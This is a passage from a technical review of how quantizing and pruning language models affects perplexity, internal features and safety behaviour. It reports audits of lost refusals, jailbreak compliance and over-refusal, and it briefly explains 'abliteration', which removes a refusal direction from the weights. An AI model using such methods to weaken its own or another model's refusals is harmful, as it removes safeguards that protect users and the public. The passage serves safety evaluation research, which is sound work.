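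A 3-nat rise in loss divides a token's probability by about 20. If the word that opens the refusal had a probability of 0.90, it now has 0.045, and the model will usually begin some other reply. Perplexity barely changes, because the loss on that one token would have to rise by about 100 nats to increase it by 1%.

Changes in opposite directions also cancel. If one token became harder to predict by 3 nats and each of the other 9,999 became easier by 0.0003 nats, perplexity would stay at 10. The usual reference texts make damage to refusals even harder to detect, because general web text contains few refusals and Wikipedia articles contain practically none. On a text without refusals, perplexity can reveal this damage only if it also affects ordinary prose.

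*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves a formal version of this argument for models that copy strings of symbols. For a wide class of transformers, if the model copies one sufficiently long string correctly and with high confidence, it must copy some other string wrongly. As the strings get longer, the logarithm of perplexity on the failed copy still approaches zero, the value for a perfect prediction.

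The arithmetic doesn't show that perplexity will miss damage in practice. Compression changes weights throughout a model, so it may harm common and rare behaviour together. A rise in perplexity would then be a useful sign of damage to both.

### Changed answers behind a stable score

Accuracy on a question set can hide changes in the same way. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and its compressed copy gets eight of those wrong but seven others right. Accuracy falls by one point, although 15 answers have changed between right and wrong. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) calls these changes flips and recommends counting them. It separates capability metrics, such as accuracy and perplexity, from distance metrics, such as flips and KL divergence, which directly compare the copy with the original.

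KL divergence can't be negative at any position, so changes at different positions can't cancel out. But it is usually averaged over positions, so a small average can hide a large change at one of them. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) examines this using 802 compressed configurations. The share of changed decisions grew roughly with the square root of the divergence, so the spread of the divergence across tokens matters.

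Suppose two builds both have an average divergence of 0.01 nats. The first has 0.01 nats at every token, and the second has 1 nat at one token in 100 and zero elsewhere. The average square root of the divergence is 0.1 for the first and 0.01 for the second. By this rough rule, the second build changes about a tenth as many decisions, but its changes are concentrated in a few places. It could still be less safe than the first if those places are where refusals begin.

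Divergence was still a good guide for comparing builds against the same reference. When two builds' rates of changed decisions differed by at least 10%, the build with the smaller divergence changed more decisions in only 0.2% of pairs. This rose to 8.1% for comparisons across texts and 10.8% across models.

### Facts, definitions and numerical questions

Pruning can reduce a model's accuracy on factual questions before it noticeably changes perplexity. In *Compressing LLMs*, Jaiswal, Gan and colleagues (2023) pruned Vicuna chat models and considered a pruned model acceptable on a task if it lost no more than 5% of the original's performance. On factual questions, several methods met this standard at 20–25% sparsity, but none did at 30–35%. The paper reports no significant change in perplexity until 45–60% sparsity.

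That description of perplexity is generous at the upper end of the sparsity range, since Wanda raised LLaMA-7B's perplexity considerably at 50% sparsity. The finding is more convincing at around 30%, where factual answers had already suffered. When Jaiswal and colleagues put a relevant document in the prompt, models remained good at finding answers in it even with half their weights removed. Pruning therefore seems to have damaged recall of stored facts at lower sparsity than it damaged the ability to find answers in a supplied text.

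Quantizing activations has a similar effect on factual recall. In *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026), perplexity rose by 6–16% at tuned settings, while accuracy on questions answered from memory fell by 10–23%, with the largest losses on rarely seen facts. Perplexity ranked the quantization methods in the right order, but only while the rounding error behaved like random noise. Replacing the real error in Llama-3.2-3B with random noise of the same size left perplexity unchanged but made the loss in accuracy 3.1 times as large. Unlike the pruned Vicuna models, these models also became worse at retrieving information from the prompt, so not every kind of compression preserves that ability.

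Two builds can also have similar increases in perplexity but differ greatly in what they can still do. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) tested whether small quantized models could still define rare words. Perplexity rose by nearly half in two of the builds, but one lost 3.6% of its definitions and the other lost 43.6%. Across nine builds at the 2-bit level, however, perplexity and lost definitions had a rank correlation of 0.96. Perplexity was good at identifying badly damaged builds but poor at predicting how many definitions a particular build had lost.

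Perplexity can also misrank compression methods when the task is far enough from ordinary prose. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) compared compressed models on financial tasks. Perplexity on WikiText ranked the methods correctly for classification but not for numerical questions, where GPTQ had better perplexity than AWQ but gave worse answers. Models pruned with Wanda kept much of their classification performance but lost most of their accuracy on numerical questions.

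### Ranking layers by perplexity and by mathematics

These comparisons concern finished builds, but an importance score based on perplexity has to pick the right layers to protect. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in *Beyond Activation Alignment*, using LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They rounded one layer at a time to 3 bits, left the others at 16 bits, and measured the relative change in perplexity on WikiText-2, in loss on the answers to GSM8K (school mathematics problems), and in loss on the answers to ARC-Challenge (science questions). The table gives Kendall's $\tau$ for each pair of layer rankings.

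| Rankings compared | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity and mathematics | −0.08 | 0.02 |
| Perplexity and science | −0.20 | 0.38 |
| Mathematics and science | 0.20 | 0.08 |

The rankings of layers by sensitivity on perplexity and on mathematics were unrelated in both models. On LLaMA, the two rankings shared two of their top eight layers, the number expected by chance. On Qwen, they shared two of their top seven, against 1.75 expected by chance. But perplexity was informative about science questions on Qwen, where four of the top seven layers matched.

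Wang and colleagues call this the "Perplexity Illusion" and conclude that choosing layers by perplexity protects the wrong ones for reasoning. Their measurements, each based on only 64 samples, are too noisy to support such a strong claim. Apart from LLaMA's last layer, which was by far the most sensitive on all three measures, the changes in mathematics loss ranged from −1.08% to 2.20%. Rounding seemed to improve mathematics in 10 of the 32 layers and science in 24. Random error in either ranking pulls the correlation towards zero, so some of the disagreement may come from the small samples. Ranking the layers again on different mathematics problems would show how stable the ranking is.

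The mathematics score, like the logarithm of perplexity, is an average loss per token, so the experiment compares the same kind of measure on different texts. If the disagreement is real, it is a reason to change the reference text, but not necessarily to stop using loss as a measure.

Wang and colleagues then built versions of LLaMA-3-8B with an average of 3.5 bits. They also varied the calibration mixture, but these builds all used Wikipedia text.

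| Basis for allocating bits | WikiText-2 perplexity | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model at 16 bits | 7.25 | 49.8% |
| Equal bits | 9.18 | 23.3% |
| Random choice (average of three) | 8.97 | 30.6% |
| Perplexity scores | 9.14 | 23.1% |
| Perplexity and mathematics scores | 8.59 | 33.7% |

The build in the fourth row, which used perplexity scores, did no better than random allocation on either mathematics or perplexity. If the scores had protected general prediction at the expense of mathematics, its perplexity would have been low. The combined scores gave the best result on both measures. This suggests that the perplexity-based allocation was poor, perhaps because of how it turned scores into bits. Elsewhere in the paper, Wang and colleagues say the weight given to each score hardly matters because the two scores produce correlated rankings. This explanation contradicts their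 main claim.

### Damage to features

Another way to look for hidden damage is to compare the activations inside the two models. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, with only a few active for any one token. A feature often corresponds to a recognisable concept.

In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan ran the same text through an original model and its round-to-nearest copies and passed the activations from one layer through the same autoencoder. The measure of survival for a feature is the correlation between its two series of activations,

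$$c = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(x, y)}{\sigma_x\,\sigma_y}.$$

Here $x$ is the feature's activation in the original model, $y$ is its activation in the copy at the same token, and $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ are their standard deviations. The correlation is 1 if the two activations rise and fall in exact proportion. A feature survives if the correlation is above 0.9, is degraded if it is between 0.5 and 0.9, and is damaged if it is below 0.5. Only active features count, which are those that fire on more than 0.1% of tokens in the original model. Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, had 7,144 of them.

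| Bits | Change in perplexity | Survived | Degraded | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0% |
| 7 | −5.6% | 81.3% | 18.7% | 0% |
| 6 | +4.0% | 51.3% | 48.7% | 0% |
| 5 | +17.7% | 27.7% | 66.4% | 5.9% |
| 4 | +46.1% | 12.4% | 32.9% | 54.7% |

At 7 bits, perplexity improved by 5.6% while 18.7% of the active features degraded, so an engineer who looked only at perplexity might prefer the 7-bit model to the original.

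The perplexity figures are odd, though. The original model scored 458 when the evaluation split the text into separate blocks of 256 tokens, and 46 with overlapping windows of 2,048. Rounding to 8 bits made perplexity worse, while the coarser 7-bit rounding improved it. At 6 bits, perplexity rose by 4.0% with the short blocks and fell by 3.5% with the long windows. The improvement at 7 bits was repeatable across five different samples of text and both window lengths, but because the original model's perplexity was so high, it may still reflect this evaluation more than quantization in general.

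The survival figures also depend on how and where survival is measured. For the 6-bit copy of Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, lowering the survival threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 raised the share of surviving features from 62% to 80%. At an earlier layer of the same copy, 99.95% of features survived. Correlation ignores scale, so a feature that always fired at half its original strength would have a perfect score. The cutoff for active features also excludes any that fire on only one token in 10,000, like the refusal token in the opening example.

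Pruning damaged many of the same features as quantization. Duan pruned the smallest weights until perplexity roughly matched that of the 6-bit copy, then ranked the features by damage. The rankings for pruning and quantization had a correlation of 0.98 in both models. On Gemma, 38.6% of features survived pruning and 51.3% survived quantization, although the pruned copy's perplexity was also slightly worse.

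*When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (Gupte, Zhang and Khalili, 2026) proves an upper limit on how much worse an autoencoder reconstructs a model's activations after pruning. The limit grows with the average squared change in a layer's output. The pruning method therefore matters, because Wanda and SparseGPT are designed to keep this change small, while magnitude pruning doesn't take it into account.

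Experiments by Gupte and colleagues also show how an average can hide broken features. They removed half the weights of Gemma-2-2B and tested the autoencoders at every layer. One score measures how well the model's predictions hold up when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the real activations. Another measures whether removing the features for one concept affects that concept and leaves others alone. In the middle layers, magnitude pruning lowered the first score by only 2.5%, from 0.989 to 0.964, but the second by 79%, from 0.042 to 0.009. With Wanda, the second score fell to 0.030. Gupte and colleagues point out that the first score could be 0.99 with 5% of the features behaving wrongly. Perplexity is also an average and has the same weakness.

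### Rare features often survive

Evidence from pruning goes against a possible inference from the averaging argument, that compression destroys rare behaviour first while perplexity reflects only common behaviour. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) trained separate autoencoders on original and pruned models. They counted a feature as surviving if it and a feature in the other autoencoder were each other's closest match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They divided the original features into five equal groups by firing frequency.

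| Model and pruning | Rarest fifth surviving | Most frequent fifth surviving |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, magnitude, 30% | 76.0% | 14.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B, Wanda, 30% | 85.2% | 35.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Wanda, 30% | 95.7% | 56.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Wanda, 50% | 91.3% | 22.9% |

In 11 of 17 conditions, feature survival fell at each step from the rarest group to the most frequent. Borobia and colleagues suggest that frequent features share many weights with one another, so pruning is more likely to disturb them, while rare features share fewer.

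The method could explain part of the pattern. Two autoencoders trained on the same model from different random starting points shared fewer than 4% of their features, so matches depend heavily on the starting point. If the autoencoders for the original and pruned models started from the same point, rare features might match because training had moved them less. But Duan avoided this problem by using one fixed autoencoder, and still found that frequent features were more vulnerable. The strongest single predictor of survival in that study was a feature's peak activation. At 6 bits on Gemma, 5% of features in the lowest quarter by peak activation survived, compared with 92% in the highest quarter. A rare feature that fires strongly may therefore be fairly likely to survive.

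Whether a feature survives pruning is a poor guide to how much it matters, so a count of lost features can't show whether the model has lost anything it relied on. Borobia and colleagues switched off features one at a time and measured how much the model's predictions changed, using KL divergence. In the unpruned Gemma 3 1B, the average was 0.695 for the 100 features that matched best after pruning and 0.696 for the 100 that matched worst. The differences were similarly small in the other models.

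### A circuit that picks the wrong name

A circuit is a group of model parts that together carry out a specific task, so damage to one is easier to interpret than a lower correlation. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, studied a circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2. The circuit helps the model complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some of its heads find the right name and copy it to the output.

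They removed whole attention heads or MLP neurons, choosing them by the size of their weights or at random. The table gives perplexity on simple stories and the share of 300 test sentences in which the model preferred the correct one of two names. Random guessing would score 50% on the name test.

| Parts removed | Perplexity | Correct name preferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5 | 94.8% |
| 30% of heads, by size | 23.4 | 51.4% |
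| 30% of neurons, by size | 74.6 | 17.7% |
| 30% of heads, at random | 140.1 | 36.4% |
| 50% of neurons, by size | 262.3 | 33.7% |
| 70% of neurons, by size | 18,934 | 42.2% |

The version with 30% of its neurons removed by size still had all 26 heads, but it systematically chose the wrong name. One copying head put 65% of its attention on the wrong name and 5% on the right one. The heads still copied names, but the information that determined which name they copied had changed. Someone who checked only that the circuit's parts were present would have missed the failure.

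This version had lower perplexity than the one with randomly removed heads, although it did worse on the task. Removing more neurons raised perplexity enormously while bringing the choice of name closer to a coin toss. But perplexity didn't hold steady in any of these cases. Most engineers would reject a build whose perplexity rose from 11.5 to 74.6, so the result shows that perplexity can misrank damaged models, but not that a perplexity check would have missed the damage to this one.

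The cause is also uncertain, because the paper's method section describes removing the neurons with the smallest weights, but its explanation is that the neurons with the largest weights were lost.

Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest that pruning could reverse a safety mechanism in the same way. GPT-2 has no safety training, so they couldn't test this.

### From lost features to lost refusals

Pruning and quantization may harm refusals and general ability differently. Research published in 2024 found that the weights important for refusal overlap only partly with those important for general ability. A score computed on ordinary text may therefore leave some of the weights behind refusals unprotected. Because some weights are important for both, heavy damage to either behaviour is likely to affect the other.

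None of the feature or circuit studies proves that a lost feature changes safety behaviour. Duan leaves tests of safety-relevant behaviour to future work, and Borobia and colleagues did not select the features they switched off for any connection with safety. To establish the link, researchers would need to identify features that cause refusals in the original model, then show that compression damages them and that repairing them restores the refusals. Counting refusals before and after compression is much easier, and it can reveal a change even when nobody knows which features caused it.

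## Refusal and other safety behaviour after quantization

Early safety audits of quantized models were fairly reassuring. In 2024, Hong and colleagues tested compressed models on eight aspects of trustworthiness. According to Abbas and colleagues, the study found moderate quantization largely harmless. According to *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026), the study also found it generally safer than pruning. Also in 2024, Xu and colleagues argued that perplexity is a poor guide to safety after compression. Later audits have compared more builds of the same models, and their results range from almost no change in refusals to the loss of more than half of them.

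### Stable quality scores and falling refusals

Kadadekar tested whether good quality scores justify skipping safety tests. The audit covers 51 builds of six models with about 1 to 7 billion weights. Each model appears in several llama.cpp formats, and the set also includes five AWQ and six GPTQ builds at 4 bits. Six of the 51 builds are baselines, and the other 45 are compressed. Each build answered about 735 prompts for quality and 468 for safety. Two of the three quality scores, BERTScore and ROUGE-L, measure how closely a reply resembles a reference answer, and the third measures coherence. Kadadekar did not use perplexity, so the audit tests a different shortcut from the one in the previous section.

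In nine builds, quality stayed within 2 points of the baseline or improved, while the refusal rate fell by at least 10 points. The changes below are in percentage points.

| Model | Build | Change in BERTScore | Change in refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
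| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |

Seven of the nine dangerous builds used AWQ or GPTQ, although these methods produced only 11 of the 45 compressed builds. Two more AWQ and GPTQ builds, both of Qwen2.5-1.5B, lost both quality and refusals, so a quality check would have caught them. Refusals in the dangerous builds also tended to open in more varied ways and run longer, and Kadadekar uses this pattern to build a screening index.

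The llama.cpp formats did much better than AWQ and GPTQ. Kadadekar also had a language model judge the replies, and the refusal rate it measured changed by at most 2.7 points in the six Q4_K_M builds. The largest change was 8.2 points for Q3_K_S, 16.4 for Q2_K, 51.4 for GPTQ and 56.8 for AWQ. Even so, Kadadekar rejected one of the six Q4_K_M builds after combining all the safety tests.

The table does not use judged refusal, and the choice of measure can affect the result. On Mistral-7B's Q4_K_M build, a pattern-matching detector and the judge disagreed by 65 points. No Q3_K_S build changed judged refusal by more than 8.2 points, so the one in the table would not have reached the 10-point threshold on that measure. The largest AWQ and GPTQ losses are too big for the difference between measures to explain. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 items and agreed with the first on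 89.9% of them. This changed none of the nine classifications, but no people checked the labels.

Rounding may not fully explain those losses, because rounding a 1-billion-weight model to 4 bits should not improve its text by 8 points. Kadadekar ran the llama.cpp builds through Ollama and the AWQ and GPTQ builds through other libraries, and differences in how the software formats a chat could affect both quality and refusals. Abbas and colleagues tested the same 1B Llama model in NF4, a 4-bit format that places more of its allowed values near zero, and its refusal rate on AdvBench changed by only 0.4 points. NF4 rounds differently from AWQ and GPTQ, so this doesn't refute Kadadekar's result, but it shows that quantizing this model to 4 bits doesn't necessarily break its refusals.

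Kadadekar also correlated each quality measure with each safety measure within each model. All 36 pairs correlated positively in some models and negatively in others. BERTScore, for example, correlated positively with refusals in three models and negatively in three. Each correlation uses only a few formats, so noise could produce many of these differences in sign. The nine builds are better evidence, because an engineer who checked only quality could easily have released them.

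### Rounding errors of the same size

Kaya tested whether refusal after 4-bit quantization depends on the size of the weight change or on its pattern, since many other patterns would change the weights by the same amount. The tests used Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, and the main 4-bit builds used round-to-nearest with groups of 64.

Kaya measured refusal in two settings. In the forced start, Kaya wrote the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to each of 562 harmful requests and let the model continue. In the free start, the model wrote the whole reply to each of 400 jailbreak prompts, which disguise or reframe a harmful request to get around refusals.

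Safety behaviour changed in two of the three models after quantization, in opposite directions. With a forced start, the share of Qwen2.5-3B's replies that a judge model labelled harmful rose from 18.0% to 24.2%. Based on human labels, the increase was 19.4 points, with a 95% interval from 6.0 to 33.4. With a free start, the share of jailbreak prompts that Llama-3.2-3B complied with fell from 45.0% to 34.8%, a drop of 10.3 points before rounding. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either setting.

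Llama's compliance fell after quantization, but the 4-bit build also refused 15.2% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, up from 9.5%. The fall in compliance therefore does not mean that quantization made the model safer. It seems to have become more likely to refuse requests in that style rather than better at recognising harm, although this comparison was exploratory.

To separate size from pattern, Kaya computed the rounding error $E = \hat W - W$ for every quantized matrix and built models with weights

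$$W + aE.$$

Setting $a$ to 1 reproduces the 4-bit build, and −1 reverses the sign of every error. Kaya also halved and doubled the errors. In three more builds of each model, Kaya shuffled the errors within each group of 64 weights, and in another three replaced them with Gaussian noise of the same total size in every row. The table shows the changes in harmful or compliant replies in percentage points, and the loss as the average increase in nats per token on the original model's own replies to harmless prompts.

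| Error added | Qwen2.5-3B, loss | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, loss | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the real error | 0.033 | +2.7 | 0.005 | −5.8 |
| Real error | 0.144 | +6.2 | 0.038 | −10.3 |
| Twice the real error | 0.855 | +10.7 | 0.224 | −17.8 |
| Reversed error | 0.131 | −3.0 | 0.061 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled errors, average of three | 0.167 | +0.6 | 0.067 | −4.8 |
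| Random noise, average of three | 0.161 | +0.2 | 0.064 | +2.5 |

The size of the error was not decisive, since the last three rows do not resemble the second. Reversing the error reversed the estimated shift in both models, and the six shuffled and random builds averaged +0.4 points for Qwen and −1.1 for Llama. The evidence is less clear for Llama, where shuffled errors produced almost half of the real shift on average. Individual builds also varied widely, from −7.3 to +6.5 points. Neither reversed build differed significantly from the original model, though both differed clearly from the real 4-bit build.

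The expansion behind many importance scores offers an explanation. Let $B$ be the probability that the model complies, and let $g_B$ contain its slopes with respect to the weights. For small errors,

$$\Delta B \approx a\,g_B^\top E, \qquad \Delta L \approx \tfrac12 a^2 E^\top H E.$$

The loss $L$ has almost no first-order term because the original model is close to the best possible predictor of its own replies. Compliance has no such minimum at the original weights, so its first-order term can be large and have either sign. Suppose compliance has slopes of 2 and −1 with respect to two weights. Pairs of weight errors of the same size can then have different effects. Errors of 0.1 and −0.1 raise compliance by 0.3, errors of −0.1 and 0.1 lower it by 0.3, and errors of 0.1 and 0.1 raise it by only 0.1.

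The formulas also predict that halving the error will halve the change in behaviour but cut the added loss to a quarter. Kaya's results roughly match this. In Llama, half the error added only 0.005 nats, which raises perplexity by about 0.5%, but compliance had already fallen by 5.8 points. An engineer judging by perplexity would probably accept that model. This is a more direct problem for perplexity scores than the averaging of rare tokens, because the loss can stay small even if refusals are common in the reference text.

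Comparisons between models and formats support the same conclusion. At 4 bits, Llama lost the least likelihood of the three models and had the largest free-start shift. MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format, reduced likelihood more than any other round-to-nearest format in every model. It changed Qwen2.5-3B's forced-start behaviour by only −0.7 points but lowered Llama's free-start compliance by 16.0 points.

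More bits did not reliably help either. Qwen2.5-3B's harmful continuations rose by 4.1 points with groups of 32 (5.00 bits per weight) and by 8.0 points with a mixture of 4-bit and 6-bit matrices (4.77 bits per weight). Q4_K_M also used 5.00 bits per weight in these files but shifted neither model significantly. AWQ reproduced most of Qwen's shift (+4.8 points) but not Llama's. GPTQ lowered Llama's compliance by 5.2 points, and Kaya excluded the Qwen GPTQ build because it had failed outright. No 8-bit build produced a significant shift after correction for multiple tests.

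These results show that an engineer can't infer the change in refusals from the number of bits or the likelihood alone. They concern three small models, and Kaya generated the main replies with greedy decoding, so they don't show that Q4_K_M is generally safe or that AWQ is generally unsafe.

### The refusal direction

A check on the model's activations might seem to avoid these problems. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that, in many chat models, refusal depends largely on one direction in the activations. An engineer can estimate it by subtracting the average activations for harmless requests from those for harmful ones:

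$$r = \bar x_{\text{harmful}} - \bar x_{\text{harmless}}.$$

Removing this direction from a model's weights suppresses most refusals. People call the result an abliterated model.

Quantization barely changes the refusal direction. Kadadekar found that the cosine similarity between the refusal directions of the original and quantized models stayed above 0.97 in every AWQ and GPTQ build tested, including those whose refusal rates had fallen by more than 50 percentage points. The similarity was no lower in the dangerous builds than in the others. Kaya cites an earlier study by Chhabra and Khalili that found similarities above 0.99 for 8-bit and AWQ models.

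The cosine between the two models' refusal directions doesn't measure how far a particular prompt's activation lies along them. Suppose the refusal direction is the first axis in both models, and each refuses when an activation reaches 2 along it. A harmful request might produce the activation (3, 1) in the original and (1, 1) in the compressed copy. The original would refuse and the copy would comply, although the cosine is exactly 1. Later layers in the two models may also respond differently to the same position along the refusal direction.

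Kaya therefore measured each model's position along the original refusal direction by projecting its activation at the start of the reply onto that direction. With a forced start, the 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B moved 0.80 units away from refusal, and the build with reversed errors moved 0.13 units towards it. These shifts fit the change in behaviour. But MXFP4 also moved Qwen 0.61 units away from refusal, and one random-noise build moved it 0.66 units, without a significant change in harmful replies. With a free start, the ordinary 4-bit build moved further still, by 1.42 units, but its compliance did not change significantly.

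In Llama-3.2-3B, the 4-bit build moved slightly towards refusal, by 0.13 units, consistent with its behaviour. The build with doubled errors refused most often but moved 0.33 units away from refusal. Across builds, the correlation between movement towards refusal and compliance was −0.44 in Qwen and −0.54 in Llama. Only the Llama correlation was statistically significant, and only barely. A build's position along the refusal direction gives some information about its refusals, but too little to decide whether the build is safe.

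Kadadekar tried several other internal measures. One was the quantization error of the 5% of neurons in each tested layer whose activity differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. Their error was 1.39 times that of other neurons, so AWQ and GPTQ may protect them less well. But the ratio was about the same in dangerous and harmless builds. Changes in the model's uncertainty about the first token didn't distinguish the two kinds of build either.

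### Quantizer, bit-width and language

The safest quantizer can also differ between models. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) compared four methods on 1,067 questions selected as likely to make a model decline on ethical grounds. AWQ and QUIK round weights individually, and QUIK also leaves some important ones unrounded. AQLM and QuIP# round weights in groups, replacing each group with an entry from a shared list. The table gives the percentage of replies that a judge model labelled safe.

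| Build | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 93.1 | 84.8 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 89.5 | 83.1 |
| QUIK, 4 bits | 93.3 | 76.4 |
| QuIP#, 4 bits | 84.4 | 79.5 |
| QuIP#, 2 bits | 84.3 | 70.1 |
| AQLM, 2 bits | 89.0 | 77.9 |

Among the 4-bit methods, QUIK was the safest on Llama and the least safe on Mistral. On Llama, the 2-bit AQLM build was safer than the 4-bit QuIP# build. Kharinaev and colleagues later extended the audit to 66 quantized builds and, according to Kaya, still found no method that was consistently safest.

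Five linguists also labelled replies from some of the Llama builds. They labelled 90.6% of the original model's replies safe, compared with 78.8% for the 2-bit QuIP# version. About half of this drop came from unsafe replies, which rose from 7.4% to 13.5%. Most of the rest came from gibberish or repeated text, which rose from 0.7% to 6.3%. A lower safe share at very low precision can therefore be partly due to the model no longer writing coherently.

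English results can also understate the damage in other languages. Al Hakim and colleagues tested three models with 7 or 8 billion weights on harmful instructions in English, Korean and Arabic, and averaged the results over three random seeds. The table gives the percentage of safe replies. LLM.int8() stores weights in 8 bits and rounds most activations to 8 bits as the model runs.

| Model and language | 16 bits | LLM.int8() | AWQ, 4 bits | GPTQ, 4 bits |
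|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B, English | 92.9 | 93.1 | 93.7 | 93.4 |
| Gemma-7B, Korean | 50.9 | 49.8 | 45.3 | 43.9 |
| Gemma-7B, Arabic | 57.1 | 58.8 | 56.0 | 55.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, English | 83.3 | 83.1 | 80.6 | 78.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Korean | 15.2 | 13.3 | 9.6 | 6.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Arabic | 31.9 | 28.3 | 24.7 | 15.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, English | 87.1 | 88.1 | 87.7 | 87.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Korean | 81.3 | 81.8 | 80.2 | 74.5 |
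| Qwen2.5-7B, Arabic | 81.4 | 81.8 | 77.6 | 72.3 |

GPTQ hardly changed Qwen's safety in English but lowered it by 6.8 points in Korean and 9.1 in Arabic. In Llama, it cut the number of safe replies by about half in both languages. The Llama GPTQ build had other serious problems, though. Its accuracy on SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about safety, fell from 76.5% to 34.7%. The classification also had a separate category for irrelevant or nonsensical replies, so not all of the lost safe replies became harmful ones.

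English calibration data may contribute to the gap between languages. Al Hakim and colleagues used the calibration data recommended in the original papers, which for GPTQ was English web text. Kurz and colleagues found that pruning raised perplexity in other languages more when calibrated on English than when calibrated on the language itself. But weaker safety training could have the same effect. The original Llama gave safe replies to only 15.2% of the Korean prompts, so many of its remaining refusals may have been close to failing already. Repeating the test with Korean calibration data would help separate the two explanations.

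### Over-refusal, truthfulness and bias

Quantization can change over-refusal substantially in individual models even when the average barely changes. Abbas and colleagues sent XSTest's safe prompts to eight models with fewer than 2 billion weights. On average, the models refused 18.6% of them at 16 bits and 19.1% in NF4. But over-refusal rose by 22.4 percentage points in Qwen2.5-0.5B and fell by 15.2 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B. These two models come from the same family, so a model's family doesn't reliably predict the direction of the change.

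The same audit found less change in truthfulness and stereotyping. When Abbas and colleagues scored each answer by its probability, NF4 did not significantly change any model's preference for true answers over common falsehoods. Two of the eight models changed significantly on BBQ, which tests whether a model answers "unknown" or gives a stereotyped answer when the question provides too little information. One improved by 2.6 points and the other got worse by 0.8.

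Al Hakim and colleagues found a larger effect in one model when they tested whether mentions of identity groups distort judgments about toxic comments. AWQ lowered Gemma-7B's fairness score from 0.487 to 0.412, while Llama's and Qwen's scores changed by less than 0.01. Gemma's decline is hard to interpret because the model did no better than chance on this task before quantization. Overall, there is no clear evidence that quantization consistently increases or decreases social bias.

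### Why the audits disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from differences between the models tested. Among Abbas and colleagues' eight small models, refusals fell by 18.5 points in SmolLM2-1.7B but by only 0.8 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, which refused 99.8% of the AdvBench instructions at 16 bits. Al Hakim and colleagues cite Kharinaev and colleagues' finding that larger models behave more consistently across quantization methods. This is some reason to expect smaller effects in larger models, but Kadadekar, Kaya, Abbas and colleagues, and Al Hakim and colleagues all tested models of about 8 billion weights or fewer.

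Models quantized to 4 bits can also have different rounding errors. In Kaya's experiments, even builds of one model with the same bits per weight behaved differently. The calibration texts also affect the quantized weights, so two audits that use the same model and method can still test different weights. *Q-resafe* (2025) therefore varied both the calibration texts and the quantization method when measuring safety.

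Some safety tests don't measure refusal. Kharinaev and colleagues gave SafetyBench to the original Llama-3.1-8B and to an abliterated copy, and both scored 73.9%. But 93.1% of the original's open-ended replies were safe, compared with 63.3% of the copy's. SafetyBench tests whether a model can pick the right answer to a question about safety, which it may still do after losing much of its tendency to refuse.

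The measured effect also depends on which open-ended prompts are used. AWQ lowered the safe share of Llama's replies by 0.6 points on XSafety and by 3.6 points on the questions Kharinaev and colleagues selected from it. The small changes from quantization may not stop a model from refusing plain harmful requests, but they may matter more when a jailbreak or forced start has already brought it close to complying.

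The choice of judge can change both the measured size of an effect and its interpretation. Abbas and colleagues' first keyword detector caught only 33.3% of the refusals that people had identified in a sample of AdvBench replies, partly because it did not recognise curly apostrophes. The sample deliberately included known failures, so the detector usually performed better than this. With a corrected version, the measured fall in the eight models' average refusal rate under NF4 was 4.7 points. After adjusting for the human labels, the fall was 3.6 points and harmful compliance rose by 2.6 points. The rest of the fall came from replies that were neither refusals nor harmful, such as when a small model answers without providing what the user asked for.

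A broken model can produce an even more misleading score. In Al Hakim and colleagues' tests, Gemma-7B gave only irrelevant or invalid replies after SmoothQuant rounded its weights and activations to 8 bits, but automatic classifiers still rated 100% of attacks as successful on two sets of harmful instructions. An audit that reported only those scores would have wrongly described the model as complying with every instruction in both sets. The researchers excluded this build from their later analysis.

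Safety results also vary with sampling settings. Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, varied precision together with temperature, which controls how often a model chooses less likely tokens. According to Abbas and colleagues, Prasad and Pal found that ordinary 4-bit quantization had little effect on safety in most models and that temperature had a larger effect. Most of the refusal counts from Kaya and from Abbas and colleagues come from replies generated without random sampling. Users often run the same builds at higher temperatures, where a weakened refusal is more likely to fail.

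## Refusal and other safety behaviour after pruning

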